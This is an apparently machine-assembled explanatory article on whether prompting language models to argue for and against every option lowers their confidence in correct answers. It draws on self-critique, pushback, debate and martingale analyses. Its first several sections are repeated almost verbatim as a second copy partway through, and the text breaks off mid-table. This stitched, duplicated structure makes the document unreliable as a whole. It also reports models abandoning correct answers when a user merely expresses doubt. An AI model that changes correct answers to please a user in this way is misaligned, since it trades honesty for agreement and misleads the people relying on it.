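# Whether prompting a capable model to argue both sides can lower its confidence in answers it already gets right

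## The claim and where it comes from

Some ways of wording a prompt, the request given to a large language model, raise its scores on reasoning tests. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An argue-both-sides prompt has the model write arguments for and against each candidate answer before choosing one. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) tried such a prompt on nine models and found that the largest gained least from it. They suggested in passing that a capable model that already has the right answer may talk itself out of it, because the prompt could "force an artificial and unwanted decrease in model confidence". This explanation was a guess, since they did not measure confidence.

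### One question under four prompts

CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, has a question about what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person. The options are (A) injury, (B) small cuts, (C) fever, (D) competition and (E) puncture wound. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. It picked (E), the answer in the test's key, explaining that a thrust drives the blade in and leaves a deep, narrow wound.

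Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy varied how the model had to answer a question by changing a line or two of instruction. For the plain prompt, they appended "Only respond with the correct answer", which leaves no room for written reasoning. For chain-of-thought, they used "Let's think about each option step by step". For the argue-both-sides prompt, they told the model to argue, for each choice, why it can be the answer and why it cannot, and then to select one "based on the strongest argument".

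For the fencing question, that means ten arguments. Five of them count against the right answer, namely the four for wrong options and the one against "puncture wound". With n options, a model that follows the instructions writes 2n arguments, and exactly n of them count against the correct option.

A self-critique prompt comes after the model has answered. Huang and colleagues used "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then told the model to improve its answer based on those problems. GPT-3.5 wrote that swords in regulated fencing are blunted or tipped, so a puncture wound is unlikely, and changed its answer from "puncture wound" to (D) competition. This is an answer flip, a change from a correct first answer to a wrong final one. The model had received no new information between the two answers, and the question had said that the sword was sharp. Huang and colleagues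 printed this single example from a 2023 model to illustrate a failure, so it shows what a flip looks like but not how common flips are. But the blunted-sword point is also what a model would write if told to argue why "puncture wound" cannot be the answer.

### How Argument Generation works

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy call their version of the argue-both-sides prompt Argument Generation. The algorithm takes a question x and a list of candidate answers k₁ to kₙ, and runs as follows.

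1. Collect the candidates. If the question is open-ended, the model proposes them itself, on the assumption that a model with enough knowledge to answer will also list the right answer as a candidate.
2. For each candidate kᵢ, write one argument for accepting it and one for rejecting it.
3. Rank the n pairs of arguments list-wise, meaning that the model compares the whole list at once and does not score each pair alone.
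4. Return the candidate whose pair came top.

In a variant, the model lists the implicit assumptions that would all have to hold for each candidate answer to follow from the question. It then ranks the candidates by how feasible it is for all of their assumptions to hold together. For "competition" to be right, the thrust has to happen inside an organised bout, and "result in" has to be read as something like "be part of". For "puncture wound", the blade has to reach an unprotected body.

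The prompts given to the models are looser than the algorithm. Each version is a single instruction at the end of the question, and the model does everything in one reply. In the implicit-assumptions version, the model must still argue for and against each choice, state the assumptions behind each argument, and choose based on the strongest argument. The prompt omits the algorithm's ranking by feasibility.

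Because the model argues both sides in a single reply, there is no separate ranking to inspect and, unlike with a self-critique prompt, no first answer on record. To find out whether the model "already knew" the answer, one has to run the same question separately under a plain prompt and compare.

The method assumes that the correct answer "should logically have the strongest argument supporting it". The paper gives two reasons to expect the method to work. Models do better when the text before the answer contains reasoning that leads towards it, and earlier work had found that models could rank lists of documents well without special training. Neither is evidence for the premise, and the fencing question poses a problem for it. Because a puncture wound is an injury, any argument that the thrust would cause a puncture wound is also an argument that it would cause an injury, and "injury" needs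 fewer assumptions. A model that argued carefully and ranked by feasibility should therefore return (A), which is wrong according to the answer key.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy expected Argument Generation to help mainly when the correct answer is unintuitive at first but seems more plausible once the model has written valid objections to the alternatives. They thought chain-of-thought prompting already produced the most intuitive answer well enough. They also noted that Argument Generation does not necessarily improve results on inputs that ordinary prompts handle acceptably, and these are the inputs where a strong model has the most correct answers to lose.

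### Two conjectures and a plainer explanation

The remark about confidence comes in a discussion of two tests of gender bias and stereotyping, DiFair and StereoSet. On these tests, generally more capable models did not reliably benefit more from the prompt. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy attributed this to "the possibility of more capable models deceiving themselves", in which a model supports a wrong candidate answer even though it knew enough at the start to answer.

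The conjecture is that when a model would have answered correctly, making it write a case for a wrong option lowers the probability it gives the right one, sometimes enough to change its answer. A test score would show the effect only when the answer changes. Bias tests are also an odd place to look for this effect, since it is less clear there than in a quiz what it means for a model to know the answer beforehand.

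Their other conjecture, in the paper's analysis by model size, is that large models can write convincing arguments for incorrect options, which makes valid and invalid arguments hard to tell apart. A small model's arguments for wrong options are weak, so the right answer stands out. This explanation doesn't require any loss of confidence, because a model could rank a convincing argument for a wrong option first and be as sure of that answer as it would have been of the right one. The explanation does suggest having a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them, an experiment the authors left to future work.

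They also gave the more mundane explanation that large models can often infer the correct answer without help, and that arguing or ranking gives them no new information.

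## The claim and where it comes from

The wording of a prompt affects how a large language model responds, and researchers have collected wordings that raise scores on reasoning tests. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An argue-both-sides prompt goes further by having the model write arguments for and against each candidate answer before choosing one. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, tried such a prompt on nine models and found that the largest gained least from it on average. As an explanation, they suggested in passing that arguing both sides may lead a capable model away from a right answer it already has, so that the prompt could "force an artificial and unwanted decrease in model confidence". This was a guess, since they did not measure confidence.

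### One question under four prompts

CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes a question about what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword toward a person. The options are (A) injury, (B) small cuts, (C) fever, (D) competition and (E) puncture wound. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. It picked (E), the answer in the test's key. Its stated reason was that a thrust drives the blade in and leaves a deep, narrow wound.

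Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy varied the model's task by changing a line or two of instruction. For the plain prompt, they added "Only respond with the correct answer", which leaves no room for written reasoning. For chain-of-thought, they added "Let's think about each option step by step". For the argue-both-sides prompt, they told the model to argue why each choice can be the answer and why it cannot, and then to select one "based on the strongest argument".

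For the fencing question, the model writes ten arguments. Five of them count against the right answer, "puncture wound", because four support wrong options and one opposes it directly. With n options, the model writes 2n arguments, and if it follows the instruction, exactly n of them count against the correct option.

A self-critique prompt comes after the model has answered. Huang and colleagues used "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then told the model to improve its answer based on those problems. GPT-3.5 replied that swords in a controlled match usually have blunt or covered tips, so a puncture wound is unlikely, and it changed its answer to (D) competition. The question had specified a sharp sword, and the model had received no new information since its first answer. This change from a correct first answer to a wrong final one is called an answer flip.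 Huang and colleagues included this single example from a 2023 model to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common flips are. But a model told to argue why "puncture wound" cannot be the answer might make the same point about blunt swords.

### How Argument Generation works

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy call their version of the argue-both-sides prompt Argument Generation. The algorithm takes a question x and a list of candidate answers k₁ to kₙ, and runs as follows.

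1. Collect the candidates. If the question is open-ended, the model proposes them itself, on the assumption that a model with enough knowledge to answer will also list the right answer as a candidate.
2. For each candidate kᵢ, write one argument for accepting it and one for rejecting it.
3. Rank the n pairs of arguments list-wise, meaning that the model compares the whole list at once and does not score each pair alone.
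4. Return the candidate whose pair came top.

In a variant, the model lists the implicit assumptions that must all hold for each candidate answer to follow from the question. It then ranks the candidates by how feasible each one's assumptions are together. For "competition" to be right, for example, the thrust has to happen in an organised bout, and "result in" has to be read loosely as something like "be part of". For "puncture wound" to be right, the blade has to reach an unprotected body.

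The prompts given to the models are looser than the algorithm. Each version is a single instruction at the end of the question, and the model does everything in one reply. The implicit-assumptions version still has the model argue for and against each choice, then identify the assumptions behind each argument, and then choose by the strongest argument, but it omits the ranking by feasibility.

The model gives a single reply, with no separate ranking to inspect and no first answer on record like the one a self-critique exchange leaves. Testing the claim about confidence therefore requires running the same question separately under a plain prompt and comparing the answers, to find out whether the model "already knew" the right one.

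Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy base the method on the premise that the correct answer "should logically have the strongest argument supporting it". They expect the procedure to work because models do better when the text before the answer contains reasoning that leads towards it, and because earlier work found that models could rank lists of documents well without special training. Neither reason is evidence for the premise, and the fencing question is a difficult case for it. A puncture wound is an injury, so any argument that the thrust would cause a puncture wound is also an argument that it would cause an injury, and "injury" needs fewer assumptions. A model that argued carefully and ranked by feasibility ought to return (A), which is wrong according to the answer key.

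Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy expected Argument Generation to help mainly when the correct answer is unintuitive at first but becomes more plausible once the model has written valid objections to the alternatives. They thought chain-of-thought prompting already produces the most intuitive answer well enough. They also noted that Argument Generation does not necessarily improve results on inputs that ordinary prompts handle acceptably. A strong model has the most correct answers to lose on those inputs.

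### Two conjectures and a plainer explanation

The remark about confidence comes in a discussion of DiFair and StereoSet, two tests of gender bias and stereotyping. On these tests, generally more capable models did not reliably benefit more from the prompt. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy attributed this to "the possibility of more capable models deceiving themselves", in which a model supports a wrong candidate answer even though it knew enough at the start to answer correctly.

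The conjecture is that the prompt makes a model that would have answered correctly write a case for a wrong option, and that this case lowers the probability it gives the right option, sometimes enough to change its answer. A test score would show the effect only when the answer changes. Bias tests are also an odd place to look for it, because what it means for a model to know the answer beforehand is less clear there than in a quiz.

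Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy offer their other conjecture in the paper's later analysis by model size. Large models can write convincing arguments for incorrect options, which makes it hard to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, while small models argue for wrong options so weakly that the right answer stands out. This explanation doesn't require the model to lose confidence. It could rank a persuasive but invalid argument first and be as sure of the wrong answer as it would have been of the right one. The conjecture suggests having a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them, an experiment they left to future work.

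They also gave a less striking explanation, which deserves at least as much weight. Large models can often infer the correct answer without help, and arguing or ranking gives them no new information. If so, the gain shrinks because the model has little room to improve, and it need not lose any right answers. A small overall gain is consistent with all of these explanations, because the overall score is the same whether a model kept every right answer or lost some and corrected as many wrong ones.

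Both are only conjectures, because Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy recorded task scores, mostly accuracy, and never confidence. They also ran the models with randomness switched off, so the spread of repeated answers could not serve as a substitute measure.

### Three ways to read confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model gives to an answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the usual ways of measuring it into three types. Probability-based methods use token probabilities, consistency-based methods use repeated sampling, and verbalized methods ask the model to state a number.

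Before a model emits a token, it computes a score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. On a question with lettered options, researchers can read the probability of each letter at the point where the model answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and stressed that the model must see the options first. Otherwise the probability is split among paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

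The raw probabilities can be far too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) read them from GPT-4o on four-option factual questions. They had to divide the scores by 4.1 before the softmax to bring the probabilities into line with accuracy. On a two-way choice, that correction would turn 99% into about 75%.

Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, with some randomness switched on so its answers can vary. The share of runs that end in a given answer is taken as the model's confidence in that answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test, used 100 runs per question. The method takes a lot of compute, but it works well with prompts that make a model write at length, because it counts only the final answers.

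Confidence can also be measured by asking the model to state it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has the model return an answer letter and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 is the honest figure for a pure guess among four options. But stated figures can be too coarse to show a modest drop in confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal request, whether they are right or wrong.

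Some of the lost detail is recoverable. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) makes the point that a printed digit discards the probability the model had assigned to it and to its alternatives. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts that probability back with a weighted average over the first decimal digit d:

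c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Suppose a model puts 90% on the digit 9 and 10% on the digit 8. Then c is 0.94. If a change of prompt shifts the split to 55% and 45%, c falls to 0.905, even though the model is still most likely to write a 9.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely. On a hard ten-option test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models stated a confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their own token probabilities for the same questions. In the four larger models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. They differ partly because the token probability comes from the step in which the model chooses an answer, while Kumaran and colleagues obtained the stated confidence in a separate pass, in which the model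 was shown its finished answer and rated it.

The text before an answer also affects its token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt that preceded it. For free-text answers, the average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 under the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of answers changed too, and the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757. For multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the effect on calibration was much smaller in four of the five models. Still, a plain prompt and an argue-both-sides prompt put very different text before the answer, and a token probability may change for that reason alone.

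Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight. If a model gives ten answers at 95% confidence and eight are right, the gap is 15 points. Lowering its confidence in all ten to 80% closes the gap, but also lowers its confidence in the eight right answers by 15 points. A fall in confidence in correct answers is therefore not a fault in itself, and the 2024 conjecture depends mostly on the words "artificial" and "unwanted".

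### What sets the prompt apart from pushback and debate

Much of the evidence on models that abandon right answers comes from other set-ups, which differ in who argues against the answer and what else the model has to respond to.

| Set-up | Who writes the case against the right answer | Earlier answer to defend? | Sign of disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue-both-sides prompt | The model, which also writes the case for it | No | No |
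| Self-critique prompt | The model | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| User pushback | Often nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied counterargument | A model, in an earlier session | Yes | Little or none |
| Debate | Other models, or copies of the same one | Yes, or an assigned side | Yes |

User pushback need not contain any argument. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models of that period after they had answered. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 23.5% of the answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3%. Neither challenge gives the model a reason to rethink the question, but they differ in how strongly the user seems to disagree. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) uses similar wordings, along with one in which the user proposes a different answer. An argue-both-sides prompt does not suggest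 that the user is dissatisfied with the answer. A self-critique prompt falls in between, since "find problems" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried a more neutral self-critique prompt, which began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect".

Other experiments remove the social cue and keep the argument. A template in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) has the model assess a piece of reasoning and then choose an answer, with no mention of anyone who disagrees. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues show the model an argument for one wrong option after it has answered correctly. This is closer to an argue-both-sides prompt, but the model sees only a case for the wrong answer and isn't asked to write one for the right answer.

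Debate divides the work between models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model is assigned a stance it may not abandon and aims mainly to win, while a separate judge asks questions and decides. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answered school mathematics problems, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading one another's. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses in all, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote over nine independent responses. Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of debate is closer to voting than to critique. An argue-both-sides prompt involves no vote. One model writes the advocacy, the objections and the verdict in a single reply, and a persuasive bad argument early in that reply is still in its context when it chooses.

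## What counts as a forced loss of confidence

Calling a drop in confidence "artificial" requires a standard for how confidence should move while a model argues over its answer. By the standard of probability theory, a rational reasoner cannot predict which way its own confidence will move next, but if its answer is in fact right, its confidence should rise on average. So if a prompt lowers a model's confidence in right answers on average, the drop needs an explanation.

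### How confidence should move

Take two hypotheses, that an answer is right (H) and that it is wrong. The reasoner gives H the probability P(H) and is about to find out whether some evidence E is present. H can be true with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

P(H | E) is the confidence the reasoner will have after finding E, and P(H | not E) is the confidence it will have after failing to find E. The second line averages these two later confidences, weighted by how likely each is, and the average equals the present confidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, used this rule to criticize witch trials that treated both a wicked life and a virtuous life as proof of guilt. Statisticians call this rule the martingale property. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present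 value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

The rule allows large changes in confidence as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) describe an analyst who is undecided between two models of a repeated trial, one with an even chance of success and one with an unknown chance. Five successes in a row raise the second model's probability to 84%. A sixth success would raise it to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 60%. Because the sixth success has a probability of about 80%, the likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel, so merely thinking about the sixth trial should leave the analyst at 84%.

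Suppose a language model is 80% confident in an answer. As it works, it has a 70% chance of coming across a certain consideration if the answer is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consideration turns up | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.903 |
| It does not turn up | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632 |

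The overall average is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.80, as the rule requires. But if the answer is right, the model finds the consideration 70% of the time, and its average confidence rises to 0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 = 0.822. If the answer is wrong, the average falls to 0.713. A researcher with the answer key can predict which shift to expect, but the model cannot, because it does not have the key.

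The rise on right answers is general. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove it in a few lines, though none of the colleagues they asked knew the result. Let p be the starting confidence and q a possible later one. By Bayes' rule, if the answer is right, the chance of ending at q is q/p times what it would otherwise be, so high values become more common and low values rarer. It follows that

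average later confidence, if the answer is right = p + (variance of later confidence) / p

A variance is never negative, so the average never falls below p, and it exceeds p whenever the evidence has any bearing on the answer. In the example, the variance is 0.0174 and the average rises by 0.022. A companion paper, also titled *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), shows that the average keeps rising as evidence accumulates. A hypothesis can expect to gain probability if it is true and lose it if it is false. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* illustrates this with two models that start at 0.50 each. The expected probability of one of them is 0.60 if it is true and 0.40 if it is false.

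An argue-both-sides prompt changes the two probabilities in the example. A model told to argue against an answer will do so whether the answer is right or wrong, so both probabilities are close to 1, and the existence of the argument should not change the model's confidence. Only something that depends on whether the answer is right, such as the quality of the argument, is evidence about the answer.

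The theorem concerns only averages, so in the example a rational reasoner can still end with a confidence of 0.632 in three right answers out of ten. It also assumes that the starting confidence is sound and the questions are representative. Hart and Rinott give a case where knowing more than "the answer is right" reverses the result. Three states are equally likely, and the reasoner tracks the probability that the truth is one of two of them. That probability starts at 0.667 and should rise to an average of 0.685 when we know only that the truth is in the pair. But if the truth is one particular member of the pair, the average falls to 0.657, because the evidence tends to mislead in that state. A test made up of questions whose right answers look wrong at first could lower a rational reasoner's confidence in the same way.

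### The definition

A loss of confidence counts as forced if the prompt makes a model less confident in correct answers without giving it new information that justifies the change. The drop must also be larger than the drop from asking the question again.

The last condition calls for a control, the neutral re-ask, in which the researcher puts the question again with no arguments, criticism or hint of error. Confidence can fall on a second asking for dull reasons. In particular, a researcher who picks out questions the model first got right will include some lucky answers, and luck doesn't repeat. For a set of such questions, the size of the loss is

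(plain − argued) − (plain − re-asked) = re-asked − argued

where each term is the average confidence in the correct answer under that prompt. Suppose the averages are 0.85 under the plain prompt, 0.82 on a neutral re-ask and 0.74 under the argue-both-sides prompt. The prompt then accounts for 8 points of the 11-point drop. Whether those 8 points are a forced loss depends on whether anything justified them.

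The definition is based on the probability the model assigns to the correct option, whichever answer it gives. It therefore includes cases where the model is persuaded by its own bad argument to choose a wrong option, even if it is as confident as before. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy describe a decrease in "model confidence", which suggests that the model has become unsure. Recording the probability of the model's top choice as well would show whether the model had been persuaded of a wrong answer or had become less sure.

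### Which drops count

The overconfident model described earlier is right eight times in ten. Read literally, the definition would count it as a forced loss if a prompt lowered that model's confidence from 95% to 80%. But the model's record already showed that 95% was too high. It makes more sense to count only the part of a drop that takes average confidence below accuracy. A fall from 95% to 65% would then count as a loss of 15 points, and a fall to 80% would not count at all. Whether such prompts do improve calibration is a separate, empirical question.

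A harder case is a model that discovers a real consideration by thinking longer, without any new input. Metodiev and colleagues hold that if contemplation alone gives cause to change a belief, the original model of the situation was "faulty or incomplete". A language model's understanding is normally incomplete because it has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so it can learn from reasoning just as it can from observation. "New information" therefore has to include what the model works out for itself, provided the reasoning is sound.

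The fencing question includes both a sound and an unsound argument for lowering confidence. A model that became less sure of "puncture wound" because such a wound is also an injury would be reasoning well, even though "puncture wound" is the answer in the key. The argument about blunt swords is unsound, so it doesn't justify any loss of confidence.

The theorem provides a quicker test than judging every argument this way. Sound considerations against an answer turn up more often when the answer is wrong, so looking for them should, on average, lower confidence in wrong answers and raise it in right ones. Finding such a consideration can justify a drop in confidence on a single right answer, but not an average drop across a representative set of right answers if the model was well calibrated to begin with.

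After writing several objections, a model sometimes states lower confidence in its answer while the token probability of that answer stays the same. The lower number could matter to a user who acts on it, but it doesn't support the idea that the prompt makes models abandon right answers. Token probability can also hide a loss of confidence. By the end of a long reply the model has usually written out its conclusion, so the probability of the final letter may be close to 1 even if the model could easily have concluded something else. Repeated sampling would reveal this loss.

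A forced loss doesn't require the model to change its answer. A fall in the probability of the right option from 0.90 to 0.60 counts, even though that option is still the model's first choice and the test score doesn't change with randomness switched off.

A flip is not sufficient either. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.80 on each of 100 questions and draws its answers at random from its probabilities. It gets about 80 right the first time. When asked again, it gets about 16 of those 80 wrong and about 16 of the other 20 right, although its confidence hasn't changed. The neutral re-ask would also produce about 16 flips from right to wrong, so comparing against it removes them.

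### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule about unpredictable changes of mind into a measurement. They collect a model's belief before and after reasoning on many yes-or-no questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × (belief before) + error

Belief here means the probability of "yes", and the slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A score of zero means the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so reasoning moves beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to become less extreme, which is how forced doubt would appear.

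The measure of belief differs from the usual three. He and colleagues regard both token probabilities and self-reported scores as unreliable, so they have a separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assign a probability after each step. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters on small samples. However, the judge is instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may reflect how convincing a reader would find the reasoning more than how confident the model that wrote it was.

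The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions to accept or reject conference papers. With chain-of-thought prompting, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and system prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score is a slope per reasoning step, so a score of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 0.9 moves up by 4 percentage points more in one step than a belief starting at 0.5. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, showed clearly less entrenchment than the others.

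One system prompt came close to an instruction to doubt. It told the model to "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong" and to be critical of its prior opinion. All 18 chain-of-thought scores under this prompt were positive, and the average over all set-ups was 0.072, barely below the 0.075 without any system prompt. The three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from paper review under the opposite instruction, to argue only for the existing belief. Asking these models to be self-critical in general terms did not make them generally retreat from their starting views.

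He and colleagues also had two copies of a model argue opposite sides, which is closer to an argue-both-sides prompt. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, though none was statistically distinguishable from zero. In paper review, every debate score was positive, and 13 of the 18 were higher than the matching chain-of-thought score. They nevertheless found less entrenchment with debate in a regression across all the set-ups. So the entrenchment found with chain-of-thought does not consistently appear in two-sided argument, and it mostly disappears in forecasting, where the questions have definite answers.

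Even a clear positive score can have more than one explanation. A model that starts out underconfident, giving 60% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, should predictably grow more confident as it reasons well. He and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in forecasting. Higher scores went with worse Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, and chain-of-thought set-ups with a score of about 0.04 did worse than always forecasting 50%. They could not show this link for paper review.

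A negative score would be ambiguous in the same way. The slope is negative when an overconfident model corrects itself, but also when the first measurement contains random error, because a belief recorded too high will seem to fall afterwards. The score also pools right and wrong answers, so the overall slope could be positive even if the model was forced to lose confidence in the right ones. Detecting that loss requires splitting the questions by correctness, which the Martingale Score was designed not to need.

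### Belief in the right answer across rounds of debate

A theorem about debate uses the same mathematics but follows the correct answer directly. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model each debating agent (one copy of a language model) as a list of positive weights, one for each option. The agent's belief in an option is that option's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the agent chooses it as its answer. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an option for every answer it sees supporting that option.

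Under the theorem, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next if its current belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees, including itself. Suppose five agents each have a total weight of 10, with 8 on the right option. On average, four of the five answers they see will be right, so each agent's expected belief goes from 8/10 to (8 + 4) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.80. Beliefs do change in individual debates, and some debates end with the agents surer of a wrong option, but increases in correct belief in other debates offset these losses on average.

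The condition holds if identical agents all see one another's answers. It also holds for an agent that sees only its own previous answers, a setup Choi and colleagues treat as self-refinement. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours' answers.

A rational reasoner's confidence in right answers should rise when it learns something. In the theorem, the agents' confidence stays constant because they count answers without assessing the reasons for them, and those answers come from beliefs the agents already had. Constant confidence therefore describes revision that adds no information, which makes it a natural dividing line between learning and forced loss.

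Choi and colleagues compared the theorem with the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and described the results as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonSenseQA and fell from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. But on formal logic questions it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. A nine-point drop is hard to call flat, even on a test of 126 questions, and it is in the direction that Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy's conjecture would predict. However, accuracy is only a proxy for belief here, and the agents were reading one another's answers.

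Later work has looked for conditions under which belief drifts towards the truth. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the same mathematical model but let agents weight each answer by its stated confidence. If more confident answers are more often right, expected belief in the correct answer rises. They trained two language models to state calibrated confidence and use it in debate. On ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the training data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2%, compared with 80.2% in ordinary debate. They acknowledge that the martingale analysis leaves out models that refine their beliefs through self-reflection or internal reasoning, which an argue-both-sides prompt calls for.

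Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result from different assumptions. In their model, agents infer a hidden concept behind the question from one another's replies. If at least one reply fits the true concept better than any rival concept, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without that reply. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reconciles this result with the finding that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged, concluding that debate is neutral among symmetrical agents and corrective when one of them brings a good answer. The paper proposes starting a debate only when a lead model's token probabilities show uncertainty, so that confident answers are not debated. Its proof of a benefit assumes that debate does no harm on average when no agent gives a good reply, and a forced loss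 of confidence would violate that assumption.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no upward drift with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain over majority voting with the newer Qwen3-4B. They explain gains by adding another kind of weight to the model, for evidence that comes from checking the answers. With this addition, belief in the correct answer rises only if that answer's share of the new weight is larger than its present share of belief, and falls if it is smaller.

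Zhao and colleagues' condition shows how an argue-both-sides prompt could cause a forced loss, although they were not writing about such prompts. Suppose the agent with 8 of its 10 units of weight on the right option is told to write one supporting argument for each of five options. If it gives each argument one unit of weight, the right option receives one-fifth of the new weight, and belief in it drops from 0.80 to (8 + 1) / (10 + 5), or 0.60. The loss would be unjustified, because the instruction guarantees one argument per option whichever option is right.

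## Whether a strong model can mislead itself with its own arguments

The loss in that last example comes purely from counting arguments, however good or bad they are. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy had quality in mind, since they suspected that a capable model can write a case for a wrong answer that is good enough to mislead it. For this to explain why the largest models gained least, four things have to be true:

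1. Stronger models write more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.
2. A model that judges arguments cannot fully separate persuasiveness from truth.
3. Wrong arguments in the context shift the model's final answer.
4. The shift grows with capability.

The first three would be enough for a model to argue itself into abandoning right answers. They would not be enough to make a strong model lose more of them than a weak one, because a model that writes better arguments may also be better at spotting their flaws. When the same model writes and judges the arguments, whether a stronger model loses more depends on which ability improves faster.

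### Models facing their own wrong arguments

Nikeghbal and colleagues tested this fairly directly by showing models arguments for wrong answers that the models had written themselves. In the first stage, a model sees a multiple-choice question and must write exactly 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences making the strongest possible case for a wrong option and attacking all the others. It may not use hedging words such as "however" and "although", but it may decline with a fixed refusal phrase. In the second stage, the same model answers the question in a fresh session. If its answer is correct, it then sees the argument, introduced as reasoning that supports another choice, and is asked, "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?"

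The experiment used seven models and 2,052 questions, sampled evenly from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of school, university and professional knowledge. Each model argued for every wrong option, with randomness switched off. The flip rate is the share of these challenges after which the model gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Flip rate, author not stated | Flip rate, argument attributed to the model itself | Share of the most effective arguments it wrote |
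|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 21.5% |
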